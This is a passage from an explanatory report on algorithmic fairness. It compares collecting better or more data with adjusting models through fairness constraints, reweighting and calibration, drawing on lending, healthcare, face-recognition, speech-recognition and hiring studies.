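Even among the people the bank should approve, recorded defaulters outnumber recorded repayers, so ordinary training rejects everyone in B. Collecting ten times as many records would not help, because it would multiply every number in the table by ten and leave the proportions unchanged.

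Now suppose the bank requires equal opportunity, measured on the same faulty records. If it rejects every recorded repayer in B, it must also reject every repayer in A, which causes far too many mistakes.

| Rule | Mistakes according to the records | Recorded false negative rates, A and B | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 255 | 20% and 100% | 330 |
| Best rule for both groups | 285 | 20% and 20% | 240 |
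| Reject everyone | 525 | 100% and 100% | 600 |
| Approve everyone | 675 | 0% and 0% | 600 |

The first rule makes the fewest recorded mistakes but fails the constraint. Of the rules that meet the constraint, the best rule for both groups makes the fewest recorded mistakes, so the bank chooses the same rule it would have chosen with correct records.

This works because the bank mislabelled B's repayers at random. The 75 who still appear as repayers are typical of all 150, so the false negative rate measured on them is right. Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

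(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first condition fails, the bank does best on its records by rejecting everyone in both groups. If the second fails, it does best by approving everyone. Both conditions hold in the example, where the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65. They also hold for any amount of this kind of bias if B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third. Group A has to be large enough for its correct records to outweigh B's faulty ones. With the bias in the example, the first condition would fail if B made up more than three-quarters of the population.

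Equalized odds would rule out the best rule here, which approves 20% of recorded defaulters in A (90 of 450) but 40% in B (90 of 225) because many of B's recorded defaulters really repaid. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, likewise find that models trained on biased data can significantly violate equalized odds, while demographic parity can be robust to some kinds of bias. Demographic parity would work in this example, but Blum and Stangl give a case in which it fails because some of B's repayers are missing from the data.

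Reweighting would also work in the example. If the bank counts each recorded repayer in B three times, B has the same share of repayers as A, and ordinary training finds the best rule. But if B's defaulters are also missing from the data, the two faults can cancel out, so that the share of repayers looks right and the bank sees nothing to correct.

### How far does this result reach?

The result depends heavily on how the bias arises. Suppose the 75 mislabelled repayers were all people the best rule would approve, perhaps because staff were strict only with seasonal workers whose files were otherwise good. The best rule would then reject 30 of the 75 remaining recorded repayers, or 40%. It would fail the constraint, so the bank would end up with a different rule.

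Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited records and equal shares of true repayers in each group. The bank cannot use records it suspects of bias to check the second assumption. If the shares differ, the best rule may not have equal false negative rates even on perfect data.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. They then relax some of its assumptions, allowing the best rule to be wrong more often about some people than others, as long as its chance of error for each person stays below a fixed limit under one half and the groups still have equal shares of repayers. For other populations, they prove a similar result for models that can decline to decide uncertain cases. Another version covers any type of model if small changes in the data would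 not change which rule is best and B's repayers and defaulters go missing at nearly the same rate.

They also find that recovery can fail when the same bias affects the data repeatedly, as it might if the bank trained each new model on records shaped by the last one. Sharma and Deshpande warn that such simple models of bias cannot faithfully represent the historical and social biases in real data.

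A bank could test a constraint on simulated data before using it. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents software that adds a chosen bias to a dataset, applies a remedy, and compares the predictions with the original labels. The results apply to a real dataset only if the people using it understand well how its records became biased.

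### When a constraint inherits the error

In the health-cost case, the mislabelled patients differed systematically from the others. Patients who get less care than they need tend to have fewer visits and procedures on file, and the algorithm used that information to predict, correctly, that they would cost less.

Suppose 100 patients in each group are very sick, and 80 of the white patients and 50 of the Black patients will have high costs. A model that flags exactly the patients with high costs has a false negative rate of zero in both groups according to the cost records, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Yet it misses 20 of the very sick white patients and 50 of the very sick Black patients, and a constraint based on the cost records gives the hospital no reason to change the model.

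A constraint can also change a model's predictions in the wrong direction. In the Adult experiment, women initially had a lower false negative rate than men according to the recorded labels. A constraint based on those labels could have led the model to reject more women, although it was already rejecting too many according to the simulated true labels. Liao and Naghizadeh warn more generally that applying a constraint to biased data without considering the bias can increase unfairness.

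Medical imaging has a similar problem. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) evaluated models that outline structures in medical images against both lower-quality and gold-standard labels. The lower-quality labels misrepresented the true performance gap between age groups, which the paper calls the "Biased Ruler" effect. Training on biased labels also made the bias worse.

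### Recording a better outcome

The remaining remedy is to collect better outcome data. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the outcome each model predicted. One of these outcomes was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
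|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The resulting model predicted cost less accurately, which matters if the hospital's main aim is to save money. The choice of outcome also mattered more than doctors' judgement. Doctors had some say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

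Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the problem, although the test measured much the same thing that the new label was meant to capture. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of health, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

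The hospital already had the diagnoses on file, so it could use the better label without collecting new data. A decision-maker without such records has to think of alternative outcomes and record them, but can start with a sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the health-cost problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, in equal numbers from each race. It reports that this sample was enough to determine which of the three outcomes in the table would produce the least bias.

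The bank could start by checking whether 100 recorded defaulters from each group had actually defaulted. If 4 from A and 20 from B had in fact repaid, the difference would be 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4. That would be enough to show that recorded defaults are wrong more often for B than for A, but not to correct every record. The audit would also miss a construct gap, because it would check whether defaults are recorded accurately, not whether default is the right thing to predict.

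Some newer methods look for bad labels without a clean set for comparison. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, flag labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. Their method can reduce the resulting gaps only if it correctly identifies which group has the cleaner labels. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that error rates are a poor way to identify that group.

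If better labels are unavailable, withholding some facts from the model may help. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 master's programme applications that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then created biased versions by raising men's scores and lowering women's by b points on average. They trained models on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an AI model computes from a text.

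To measure bias, they made the same applications look male or female and compared the predicted scores. They show that

bias = bias with correct labels + 2b × how strongly the features reveal gender

The last quantity was 0.91 for the embeddings, close to its maximum of 1. When b was 1, the biased labels therefore added about 1.8 points to the difference between the male and female versions of an application. When b was 2.5, a model that admitted the top 20% of applicants chose almost no women. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender was not enough, because a model could still predict it from the remaining text with an AUC of 0.81.

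Isley and colleagues instead worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as coursework and work experience, and used a language model to score each application on them. Models trained on these measures showed almost no bias and predicted the true scores best. Adding the embeddings back moved predictions closer to the biased scores and further from the true ones.

The method has limits. When the researchers biased the scores towards economics, business and engineering majors, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, because the list included applicants' majors. The list also excludes group membership, so a bank using the method might miss real differences between groups, such as a missed winter payment meaning something different in one group than in another.

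## Which works better when the two are compared directly?

Most of the experiments so far compared one way of collecting data with another, or one way of adjusting a model with another. A bank with a limited budget needs to know whether collecting more data or adjusting the model would do more for group B.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the bank has $30,000, a record of a past loan costs $50, and putting a fairness constraint in place takes $5,000 of staff time. If the bank compared 600 new records from B with a constraint on its old data, it would be spending six times as much on one remedy as on the other. It should spend the whole budget every time:

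| | Staff time | New records |
|---|---|---|
| Collect from B | $0 | 600 from B |
| Constrain the model | $5,000 | 500 drawn at random |
| Do both | $5,000 | 500 from B |
| Do neither | $0 | 600 drawn at random |

The last row shows how much the bank would gain from more data of any kind. About 100 of those 600 records would come from B anyway.

The bank should then test all four models on the same people and report the error rates for each group, since a constraint can close a gap by making predictions about A worse. The test should use a random sample of applicants from each group, but the groups need not appear in their usual proportions. If the bank tests 500 people from each group and finds error rates of 12% and 30%, the plain average is 21%. Weighting the groups by their 1,000 and 200 applicants gives an overall rate of 15%.

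Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that targeted collection, which they attribute to Chen and colleagues among others, produces a training set that no longer resembles the population. If the test set has been curated in the same way, the measured accuracy is misleading. A test set sampled at random from each group answers part of this objection, because it will reveal any harm done by an unusual training set.

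Poe and El Mestari also argue that someone who only wants to make groups more similar should save the money and use existing processing methods. This is a good argument against collecting data to equalize approval rates. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, accurate predictions will lead to different approval rates however good the data is. But better predictions can shrink gaps in error rates between groups. Poe and El Mestari say the solution to inaccurate predictions is a more representative sample or a more robust model. Their experiment applied processing methods to three artificial datasets and did not test data collection.

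Their objection fits some collection methods well. In *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, Hasan and Pradhan (2024) start with a biased training set and add, from a large pool, the records they estimate will do most to equalize approval rates. On six datasets, adding 4% to 8% of the pool nearly closed the gap, while adding the whole pool did not, so the improvement depended on which records they left out. They compared their method with other ways of choosing records, but not with a constraint, which might have equalized approval rates without any new records.

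### Choosing labels or penalizing the model

Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, compared the two remedies using the same number of labels for each. Their model had to tell the letters "a" and "d" apart in artificial images of red or blue letters. In one dataset, one of the colours was rare. In the other, most images of each letter were a single colour, so colour was a misleading clue.

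They used an active learning method called BALD to choose which images to label. It makes 20 predictions for each image, switching off random parts of the neural network each time, and picks images for which the predictions are confident but contradict one another. If all 20 predictions are close to 50%, the image is probably ambiguous, and the model would learn little from its label. BALD does not use the colour of the letter to choose images.

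The other remedy was a penalty during training. A second network learned to predict the colour from the main network's internal representation of the image, while the main network learned to make that prediction harder. This penalty is looser than a fairness constraint because it sets no limit on the error gap.

The table gives the results after labelling 10% of the images. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues report the overall accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the colours, both on a test set with equal numbers of each colour. The worse group's accuracy is therefore the overall accuracy minus half the gap.

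| Method | Gap, rare colour | Worse group, rare colour | Gap, misleading colour | Worse group, misleading colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 4.7 points | 86.2% | 10.7 points | 81.9% |
| Random labels, equal numbers of each colour | 2.4 | 89.5% | 10.3 | 81.7% |
| Random labels and the penalty | 2.0 | 84.0% | 7.6 | 83.6% |
| Chosen labels | 2.1 | 93.0% | 3.6 | 89.9% |
| Chosen labels and the penalty | 0.7 | 93.0% | 2.2 | 91.3% |
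| Resampling, using every label | 1.1 | 92.3% | 0.5 | 94.3% |

When one colour was rare, the penalty and the chosen labels narrowed the gap by about the same amount. But the penalty made predictions worse for both colours, while the chosen labels made them much better. Doubling the penalty's strength cut the gap to 1.4 points, but predictions for the worse group were still slightly worse than with no penalty. Using both remedies together gave the smallest gap of any method limited to 10% of the labels.

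Equal numbers of each colour did not help when colour was a misleading clue, probably because most red letters were still the same letter. Resampling worked very well in that case, but it used ten times as many labels.

This is the most direct evidence that collecting the right labels can beat changing the training method. However, Branchaud-Charron and colleagues designed the images to exclude wrong labels and noise, so every label was informative. A bank's files on group B may be much less informative. Each result is also an average of only three runs. Another kind of constraint might have done better than this penalty.

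### Doing both when labels are few

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, combine label collection with an explicit constraint. Their method, FARE, starts with a pool of people whose group is known but whose outcomes are not. In the main tests, the false negative rates of the two groups could differ by at most 10 percentage points. FARE works as follows:

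1. Label a random batch of people.
2. Make ten copies of the labelled data, flip each label with a probability of 10%, and train a constrained model on each copy.
3. Choose about half of the next batch from people on whom the ten models disagree, and the other half in equal numbers from each group.
4. Label that batch and go back to step 2. When the budget runs out, train a final model under the constraint.

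Data from the people on whom the models disagree improves accuracy most. If B is small, though, nearly all of them may come from A, and the bank would have too few people from B to measure the gap. Sampling A and B equally prevents this. FARE then gives people less weight if they had a higher chance of being chosen, so that the estimates still describe the whole population.

FARE also allows for error in measuring the gap by lowering the limit by 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. A 10-point limit becomes 5 points with 400 labels and zero with 100. In one test without this margin, the final model's gap exceeded 10 points.

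Camilleri and colleagues tested FARE on six datasets, holding back a random quarter of each. They compared it with random labelling under the same constraint, and with three active learning methods designed to balance accuracy and fairness without guaranteeing any limit on the gap. One of these was Anahideh and colleagues' fair active learning. The table gives accuracy, followed by the gap in false negative rates in points, averaged over 100 trials:

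| Dataset | Fair active learning | Random labels with constraint | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 83.2%, 14.4 | 82.5%, 10.0 | 83.1%, 9.8 |
| Bank marketing | 81.3%, 4.7 | 81.3%, 4.7 | 81.5%, 4.2 |
| German credit | 67.2%, 12.4 | 66.6%, 10.4 | 66.8%, 9.7 |
| Adult | 83.2%, 10.2 | 83.1%, 6.8 | 83.6%, 6.5 |
| COMPAS | 66.6%, 30.4 | 64.6%, 9.9 | 64.3%, 8.8 |
| Crime by community | 95.5%, 6.6 | 95.0%, 7.4 | 95.9%, 5.5 |

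The experiments were designed to test FARE, but the results for the other two methods also allow a comparison between choosing which examples to label and constraining the model. Constraining a model trained on randomly chosen examples gave a smaller fairness gap than fair active learning on four datasets, an equal gap on one and a larger one on the sixth. Fair active learning was at least as accurate on all six, but never by more than 2 points. On COMPAS, the constraint cut the gap from 30 points to 10 and reduced accuracy by 2 points.

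A constraint had barely helped in Anahideh and colleagues' own experiments, but those mostly measured approval rates, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They show that which remedy works better can depend on the fairness measure and on how researchers implement the constraint.

FARE did only slightly better than random labelling with the same constraint. Its main advantage was that it needed fewer labels. On the drug, Adult and crime data, it matched the final accuracy of random labelling with 1.4 to 2 times fewer labels. If the bank needed 1,000 random labels at $50 each, that would save roughly $14,000 to $25,000. On the bank marketing and COMPAS data, the two performed about equally well.

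Camilleri and colleagues did not test random labels without a constraint, so their results cannot isolate the constraint's own effect. They also report the gap between groups without each group's error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the gap narrowed because predictions got worse for the better-served group. Meeting the limit can greatly reduce accuracy. On an artificial dataset with one very small group, FARE kept the gap to 9.5 points but was right only 59% of the time, while fair active learning was right 90% of the time with a gap of 40 points.

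### Other hospitals' patients or recalibrated scores

In these experiments, the new labels came from the same population as the old ones. Tan and colleagues studied the harder case in which a hospital has to use other hospitals' records. In that paper, which Irene Chen also co-wrote, they question what they call the "traditional dogma" of better data.

The researchers used data from 12 US hospitals, each with records of more than 2,000 intensive-care stays. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients to the training data, either from the same hospital or from one of the others, and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group. They did this with three types of model: logistic regression, a boosting method called LightGBM, and an LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in sequence.

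Adding patients' data often made predictions more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. At hospital 458, adding data from any hospital made logistic regression more accurate for white and Black patients, but nearly always less accurate for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". At hospital 420, accuracy for Black patients and "other" patients sometimes fell while accuracy for white patients rose. Adding data from the same hospital generally helped, but data from at least one other hospital usually helped more.

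These groups were sometimes very small. "Other" patients made up 5% of hospital 458's records, so a test of 400 would include about 21 of them. The same problem affects a second set of records, which Tan and colleagues used to predict deaths in hospital. Adding emergency patients to the data on urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients.

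Neither a group's share or number of patients at the added hospital nor those patients' similarity to the original hospital's patients reliably predicted whether the group would gain. The only exception was the LSTM, for which all three measures were significantly related to gains for Black patients. That may be a coincidence, because Tan and colleagues tested many combinations of measure, model and group.

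The change in accuracy was more closely related to what they call mean discrepancy:

mean discrepancy = |number predicted to have the outcome − number who have it| / number of people

In the bank's first table, 160 of the 200 applicants from group B would repay, but the model approves only 124. The mean discrepancy is 36/200, or 18%. The model must be wrong about at least 36 people, so its accuracy on this group is at most 82%. Its accuracy is 70%, because it rejects 48 good borrowers and approves 12 defaulters. The discrepancy is smaller than the error rate because it depends on the difference between those two numbers (36) rather than their sum (60).

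Tan and colleagues found that when adding a hospital reduced a minority group's mean discrepancy, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, since both measures are calculated from the same mistakes. A low discrepancy also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that approved 160 people from B would have no discrepancy even if 40 of them were defaulters.

The proposed rule is to add the hospital that most reduces the group's mean discrepancy on the test set. To use it, a hospital must already have the other hospital's records, train a model on them, and know how many test patients had the outcome. If it has labels for those patients, it can count the model's mistakes instead. The rule might be more useful to a hospital that knows a group's overall death rate from another source but not what happened to each patient. Either way, the hospital would need a separate test set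 to measure how well the chosen model works, because choosing the best result on a test set makes that result look too good.

To compare data collection with a change to the model, Tan and colleagues then recalibrated the scores using isotonic regression. For example, if only 30% of patients with scores around 50% have the outcome, the method lowers those scores to about 30%. It never reverses the order of two patients' scores. This is a form of post-processing, not a fairness constraint, because it does nothing to limit the error gap.

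The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst hospitals to add:

| Group | Calibrated? | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

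According to the paper, combining added data with calibration improves the worst case on average, but the table shows this only for white patients. For Black and "other" patients, the worst case was worse with calibration. This may be because the method learned its corrections from 200 additional patients, most of whom would be white at a typical hospital in the study.

Tan and colleagues also conclude that choosing a good data source matters more than calibration. They base this on comparing the best source without calibration to the worst source with it, which heavily favours data. In the median results, which are a fairer guide, calibration helped Black and white patients by about a point and hurt "other" patients by about a point. The table does not include calibration without added data.

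Looking only at the best and worst of 12 sources also exaggerates how much the choice matters. If none of the additions had any real effect, and the measured changes varied only by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of the 12 would still appear to raise accuracy by about 4 points on average, and the worst to lower it by about 4. These are close to the figures for Black patients. An average test set of 400 patients included about 64 Black patients, so a change of 2.5 points amounts to fewer than two of them. The researchers averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

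### How the comparisons turned out

Several studies from earlier sections also compared the two kinds of remedy as part of larger experiments. The table lists them with these three.

| Study | Comparison | Budget | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branchaud-Charron and colleagues | Chosen labels or a training penalty | 10% of images labelled | Chosen labels, and both together had the smallest gap |
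| Camilleri and colleagues | Fair active learning or random labels with a constraint | Same number of labels | The constraint on the gap, chosen labels on accuracy |
| Tan and colleagues | Another hospital's patients, with or without calibration | 1,000 added patients, plus 200 for calibration | Unclear |
| Anahideh and colleagues | Fair active learning or a constraint | At most 200 labels | Fair active learning, mainly on approval rates |
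| Pang and colleagues | Chosen records or random records with a penalty | New records for both | The penalty on Adult, mixed results elsewhere |
| Noriega-Campero and colleagues | More facts about one group or a lottery | Same average number of facts per person | More facts, for most trade-offs |
| Rolf and colleagues | A better mix of groups or reweighting and group DRO | Same total number of records | A better mix |

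Collecting data won more often than it lost, but none of these comparisons meets the full standard. They count labels, records or facts, not the total cost of each remedy in money. Noriega-Campero and colleagues come closest, because they gave both remedies the same amount of information and looked at error rates in each group. But they compared collecting data only with a lottery, and their budget left out the cost of the complete records used for training.

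Studies that account for the price of data have not tested constraining the model as an alternative. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) simulates buying data from sources with different prices and different mixes of groups. With $500 to spend, its data-collection plan led to an error rate about 2 percentage points above the best possible, while two simpler collection plans were more than 20 points above it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared many ways of adjusting a model but did not test collecting more records.

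Other studies tested only one remedy and drew conclusions about the other. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used three hospital databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They tried balanced sampling, separate models for each group, and several forms of worst-group training. With few exceptions, these did no better than ordinary training on all the data. The researchers reasonably suggest that further improvement may require larger samples or less noise, but they did not collect data to test this.

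*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* tested the remedy of collecting more data. Its model did badly on patients with both anaemia and a certain kind of lung disease, so the study added more such patients from other hospitals and left the rest of the training data unchanged. With about 2,000 of them, the AUC for this group was comparable to that of many other groups, and the AUC for all patients also rose. The study did not test a constraint, so we can't tell from it whether one would have helped as much.

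Direct comparisons are also rare in medicine more broadly. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. It sorted the remedies into changes to a model's design, existing data, training and outputs, with no category for gathering new records. About 85% of the studies reported that their remedy reduced bias, but none had tested it in a working clinic.

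## What happened when companies, lenders and employers gathered the missing data?

Most of the experiments so far reused old datasets, and their results didn't affect anyone's loan or diagnosis. The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear-cut. Some companies collected more data after an outsider published their error rates, some lenders began to consider new information about applicants, and some governments changed what employers could find out.

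### Faces

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In the two existing test sets they checked, 80% and 86% of the people had light skin, so they built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The first four columns of numbers show each program's error rates in 2017, in percent. The last two show the difference in error rate between its worst and best groups, in percentage points.

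| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 21 | 2 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 34 | 4 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34 | 17 |

Poor photographs do not seem to explain the gaps. The European parliaments generally had better pictures than the African ones, but South Africa's were clear, consistent and showed people of many skin tones. On the South African pictures alone, Microsoft's program still misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else.

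The 2018 figures come from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. Errors for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 points while errors for lighter-skinned men hardly changed, so the gap narrowed without levelling down. Each program also became more accurate overall.

It is unclear how much of this came from new data. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test photographs, started collecting more with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. To separate the effects, it would have had to train the old classifier on the new photographs and the new classifier on the old ones. IBM also stressed the importance of data, but none of the companies published enough about their training sets for outsiders to check.

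The companies may also have tuned their programs to this test. They did not have the photographs, but the 2018 paper described the test set well enough for someone to rebuild it. IBM ran its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the predictions its program was at least 99% confident about, which left out many of the hardest cases.

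The second audit also tested programs from two companies that the first had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 23%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that publishing a company's error rates encourages it to fix them. But nobody had measured these two programs in 2017, so they may have been improving as well.

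### From guessing gender to recognizing people

Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false match can lead the police to pursue the wrong person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tested hundreds of these programs on photographs their developers never see.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarizes the results as of March 2025. Among the ten best programs, the average differences in false matches were large:

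| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

The differences multiply when groups overlap. In *Face Recognition*, a June NIST presentation, Grother (2026) describes a 2023 program that wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persisted in the latest results, even as different companies took the lead.

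The most extreme ratios are uncertain because they compare small groups and depend on correct labels. If one person appears in the files under two names, a program that correctly matches her records is counted as making a false match. Such labeling errors may be more common in some countries' records than in others. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that, in practice, error rates differed between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5.

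Training data probably explains some of the gap. A 2011 study found that programs from Western countries did better on white faces and programs from East Asia did better on East Asian faces. Grother notes that some Chinese programs have low false match rates for Chinese people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists too few training photographs of a group as one possible cause of false matches for that group.

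But in some experiments, balanced training sets still left gaps in results between men and women or between races, and less balanced sets occasionally did better. Groups with equal numbers of images can also differ in other ways. One public dataset had as many Asian and Indian faces as white and African ones, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures.

The Federation of American Scientists also followed companies that had submitted several versions of their programs to NIST. Some greatly reduced the ratio between groups within two or three years. Others became more accurate overall while the ratio stayed the same or rose. So companies can narrow the gap, but improving overall accuracy is not enough to do it. Because the training data is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the companies that narrowed the gap collected more photographs or changed something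 else.

False negatives, where a program fails to recognize someone, vary much less between groups, and NIST attributes them mainly to problems with the photographs. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. More training photographs might not help a border agency with these problems. The agency needs more information about each person it photographs, which is a case for variable collection, and better lighting may be enough to provide it.

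### Speech

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through speech recognition programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. This rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

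The gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when Koenecke and colleagues compared only phrases that both groups had said in exactly the same words. They concluded that the programs had trouble with the sounds, rather than with grammar or vocabulary that was rare in the training text, and recommended training on more African American speech. Region may account for part of the gap, since the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States.

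Their study measured the problem but did not test the remedy. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) tested it at Google, in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*. Google had a huge collection of voice queries but did not know which were in African American English. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize it from the sound, combined the classifier's predictions with rough location data to select queries, and used those queries to train an existing speech recognition program further. The gap in word error rates between African American English and mainstream American English fell by 38.5%, and accuracy for mainstream speech did not fall.

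This is better evidence about data than the face audits provide, because the researchers started from the same program and changed what they trained it on. It also shows that a company may already have the records it needs. Google got this improvement by working out which of its existing recordings would help, without finding new speakers. However, more than 60% of the gap remained, and nobody had transcribed the queries by hand, so the program may have been trained on some of its own transcription errors.

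In 2025, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university, announced that they had collected 600 hours of recordings of African American English from speakers in 32 states. To find out how much the recordings help, someone would need to train the same program with and without them and test both versions on new speakers.

### Credit

Blattner and Nelson, whose work on US credit files appeared earlier, also estimated how much better information would change mortgage lending. When a file says little, a careful lender's estimate stays close to the average for similar people. Suppose the average applicant has an 80% chance of repaying and the bank's cutoff is 82%:

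| Applicant's chance if the bank knew everything | Estimate from a full file | Estimate from a thin file |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 81% |
| 70% | 75% | 79% |

The bank approves the stronger applicant when files are full, but rejects both applicants when files are thin. If the cutoff were 78%, the bank would approve both with thin files, so noise doesn't always disadvantage a group. It mostly hurts good borrowers when the typical applicant falls just short of the cutoff.

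Blattner and Nelson built a model of lenders' decisions to calculate what would happen if credit scores were as precise for disadvantaged groups as for everyone else. The gap in approval rates would shrink by about half. The rest would remain for other reasons, such as differences in average default risk between the groups. The effect is large, but it is simulated, and the simulation does not show which facts lenders would need to make the scores precise enough. The calculations with Dutta and colleagues' theorem suggested that adding a weak variable would not be enough.

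Evidence about particular facts is more mixed. In 2021 Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, began to count on-time rent in its automated assessments. It had looked at a sample of applicants who had not owned a home in the past three years and whom its system had not recommended. Rent history would have changed the result for 17% of them. Rent history therefore matters to decisions, but the figure doesn't show whether those applicants would have repaid.

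In *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit*, the research organization FinRegLab (2019) studied repayment using records from six lenders that looked at money going into and out of applicants' bank accounts. Among people with the same conventional credit score, the account data often helped separate good borrowers from bad ones. It seemed to predict repayment about equally well for different demographic groups. A lender that collected this data for everyone might therefore make fewer mistakes in every group without completely closing the gap between groups.

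Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, compared the decisions of an online lending platform, which used information such as education and employment history, with those of a more traditional model. The traditional model would have been 70% more likely to reject applicants. The people who gained most from the platform had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. As with the face programs, though, the two models differed in more than their data.

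New variables can also create gaps between groups. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) describe the case of Upstart, a US lender whose model used applicants' education, including which college they had attended. In 2020 the company agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax investigate. The firm found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants.

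To look for a fairer model, they trained versions on different subsets of Upstart's variables and compared the results. They ruled out fairness constraints, apparently for legal reasons. One version had a smaller racial gap but was somewhat less accurate. Upstart had updated its model by the time they finished. Black and colleagues call this kind of search expensive and inefficient. The Upstart search also only removed variables, so it could not show whether new facts about the rejected applicants would have worked better.

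### Employment

Laws sometimes change what employers can ask job applicants, which creates an unusual chance to see what happens when a decision-maker gains or loses a variable. Many US states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped these laws would help people with records, and Black men in particular, who are more likely than white men to have one.

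The laws can backfire if employers start guessing. Suppose an employer refuses to interview anyone who it thinks has more than a 25% chance of having a record:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Have a criminal record | 15 | 30 |
| Interviewed if the form asks | 85 | 70 |
| Interviewed if it does not | 100 | 0 |

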